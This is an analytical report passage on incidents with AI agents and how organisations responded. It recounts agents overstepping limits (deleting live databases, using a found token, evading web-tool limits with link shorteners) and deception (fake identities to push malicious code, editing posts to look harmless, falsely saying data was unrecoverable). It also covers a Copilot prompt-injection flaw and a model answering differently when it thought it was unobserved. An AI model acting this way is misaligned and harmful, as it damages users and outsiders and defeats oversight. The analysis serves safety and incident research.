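The September assessment describes a missed chance to reduce the hazard earlier. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked it. Researchers worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, and now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of such tasks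 reduced the average score for biased reasoning from 4.1 to 2.8 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst.

This decision supports one part of the permission argument, the claim that a company may reject a measure aimed at the hazard itself because the measure makes the product less attractive. It does not show that safeguards encouraged the choice. Anthropic attributes the decision to usability and weak evidence that the tasks help, and does not mention relying on its filters.

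In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension removes the exposure in those tests but does not cover employees' ordinary work with Claude, during which some of the actions had happened.

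### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents had to attack a simulated network, and the evaluators wanted conditions like those a capable human attacker would have. The evaluators also switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

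In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

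No agent broke out of its sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as its designers intended, but it did not protect people outside because evaluators had left internet access open. An assessor using layer of protection analysis would have given the sandbox no credit against this accident, because it was not designed specifically to prevent it.

People outside AISI provided most of the safeguards that prevented harm. Besides the maintainer, they included a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Its own security team noticed the problem on July 28, three days after the behavior began, when an agent sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Marius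 Hobbhahn, who leads the safety lab Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was reasonable, but that monitoring designed for it should have been running from the start.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This resembles the permission argument, because an assessment that was sound for one model was still applied to a more dangerous one, although AISI was approving a test rather than a product. Faulty instructions also contributed, because in some runs they led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

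The remedies combine both approaches. Evaluators must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default, and AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. In a later post, AISI (2026) set the standard that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, making a similar point that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

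In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI also examined whether the model had merely been confused. They recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model writes that nothing around it is real.

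### Deployed products

#### Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that builds applications for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that it had deleted his application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. That instruction was an administrative control, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

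Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the same remedy as giving the maintenance agent invented records to work on. It keeps live data out of the agent's reach during development but doesn't make the model more likely to follow instructions.

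#### PocketOS

Separate test systems did not protect PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. By Crane's account, the agent was working on a test system when it ran into a login problem, searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete data held by Railway, the company's hosting provider.

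Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so they were not an independent layer, and a single command deleted both. Railway later recovered the data and added a layer by introducing a delay before such deletions take effect. An agent's exposure includes any password or token it can find, as well as those its owner meant to give it. Restricting each token to its intended purpose would have removed the exposure in this case.

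#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot might read the email and leak internal information, without the employee clicking on anything.

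Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Microsoft had a filter for malicious instructions and restrictions on outgoing links, but researchers found ways around both. Microsoft closed this route for sending data out with a repair on its own servers, and reported that no customers had been affected. Copilot still has to read outside email and private documents to be useful, so a similar flaw could recur.

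### How the remedies compare

| Case | Hazard | Safeguards in place | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | Models skilled at hacking and reckless about outsiders, with an open connection | Safety training and a supposedly sealed environment | The environment was open, and training did not stop the attacks | Removed internet access by default and repaired training tasks; added monitors and stronger sandboxes |
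| Claude on real websites | A tendency to work around restrictions, with live web access | Limits on the web tool and the websites' own restrictions | Claude evaded the limits | Removed live web access from internal evaluations |
| AISI's tests | Models willing to deceive people, with internet access | Sandbox, safety training and general security monitoring | Training did not stop the actions, and monitoring noticed them late | Ended internet access by default; added network controls and live monitoring |
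| Replit | Agent with access to live data | Instructions and the ability to restore data | The agent ignored its instructions | Removed live data from development work |
| PocketOS | Agent able to find a powerful token | Separate test system and backups | The token bypassed the separation, and the backups shared the database's storage | Added a delay before deletion |
| EchoLeak | Assistant that reads outside email and private files | Injection filter and link restrictions | Researchers bypassed both | Closed one route for leaking data |

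Four of the six remedies withdrew access that most of the work did not require. Only Anthropic also tried to change the model's tendencies, and none of the organizations gave up the capability. This fits the view that exposure is usually the easiest part of an agent's hazard to remove. It is weaker evidence that the organizations should have known beforehand which access to withdraw, because an agent may have dozens of permissions and the one that mattered is easier to identify after an incident.

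### What incident reports can prove

Incident reports understate how well safeguards work because they mostly leave out harms that safeguards prevented. Suppose agents at many companies issue 1,000 destructive commands, safeguards stop 990, and the other 10 become public incidents. All the safeguards failed in every reported case, so someone who read only the reports might conclude that layered safeguards are useless, even though they stopped 99% of the commands.

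The benefit of removing a hazard is just as hard to see, because a company that never gave its agent a database password has no deleted database or blocked attempt to report. A list of incidents therefore cannot show which approach prevents more harm.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how carefully developers look for them. The victims in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusions, so the public would probably not know about them if the company had not searched its records. A developer with poor monitoring could report fewer incidents despite having more.

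Denominators, the numbers of runs in which an incident could have happened, make the reports more informative.

| Runs | Reviewed | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1 in 35 |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | None observed |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic counted runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and has not published how many actually had an open connection, while AISI gave every agent an open connection. The contrast between the two organizations therefore does not mean that AISI's tests made agents thousands of times more dangerous.

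AISI's finding of no incidents in 44 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1 in 15, if the runs were independent. They may not have been, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The count of incidents can also be wrong. Anthropic's first search missed a group of records that included the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case of similar severity. Most of the 481 million records gave the model no opportunity for such an attack, so dividing by that number would understate the risk. The search also relied on an AI reviewer, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled a different AI monitor.

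Even a few cases can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. After Anthropic's July disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, so one deletion at PocketOS proves that its backups were not independent, even if other companies' backups have worked.

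#### The information investigators lack

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors concern how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors concern its surroundings, such as a prompt injection or an open connection. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent understood or planned its task. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's actions, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public reports often omit this material because it is sensitive.

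Anthropic's revised explanation shows how much the missing information can matter. In July, the open connection (a contextual factor) seemed to explain most of what had happened. The cognitive factor became clear only after researchers replayed the model's decisions, and Anthropic found the dropped training tasks, a system factor, because it could examine its own training. Outsiders could have done little of this. Anthropic has published the full record of only the PyPI incident, though it has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

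Much less is public about the deployed products. Lemkin and Crane published parts of their exchanges with the agents, including the agents' explanations of why they had deleted the data. Those explanations are weak evidence, because they may reflect how the owners phrased their questions. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 during replays whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, but in 27% when they described the answer as a private note.

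Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies using agents keep the relevant records and give them to investigators on request. Comparing layered safeguards with removing the hazard would also require records of uneventful runs, showing how many agents had access to live data, how many tried something destructive, and which safeguard stopped them. Lemkin's and Crane's accounts could not provide this information, because a customer sees only one agent's failures.
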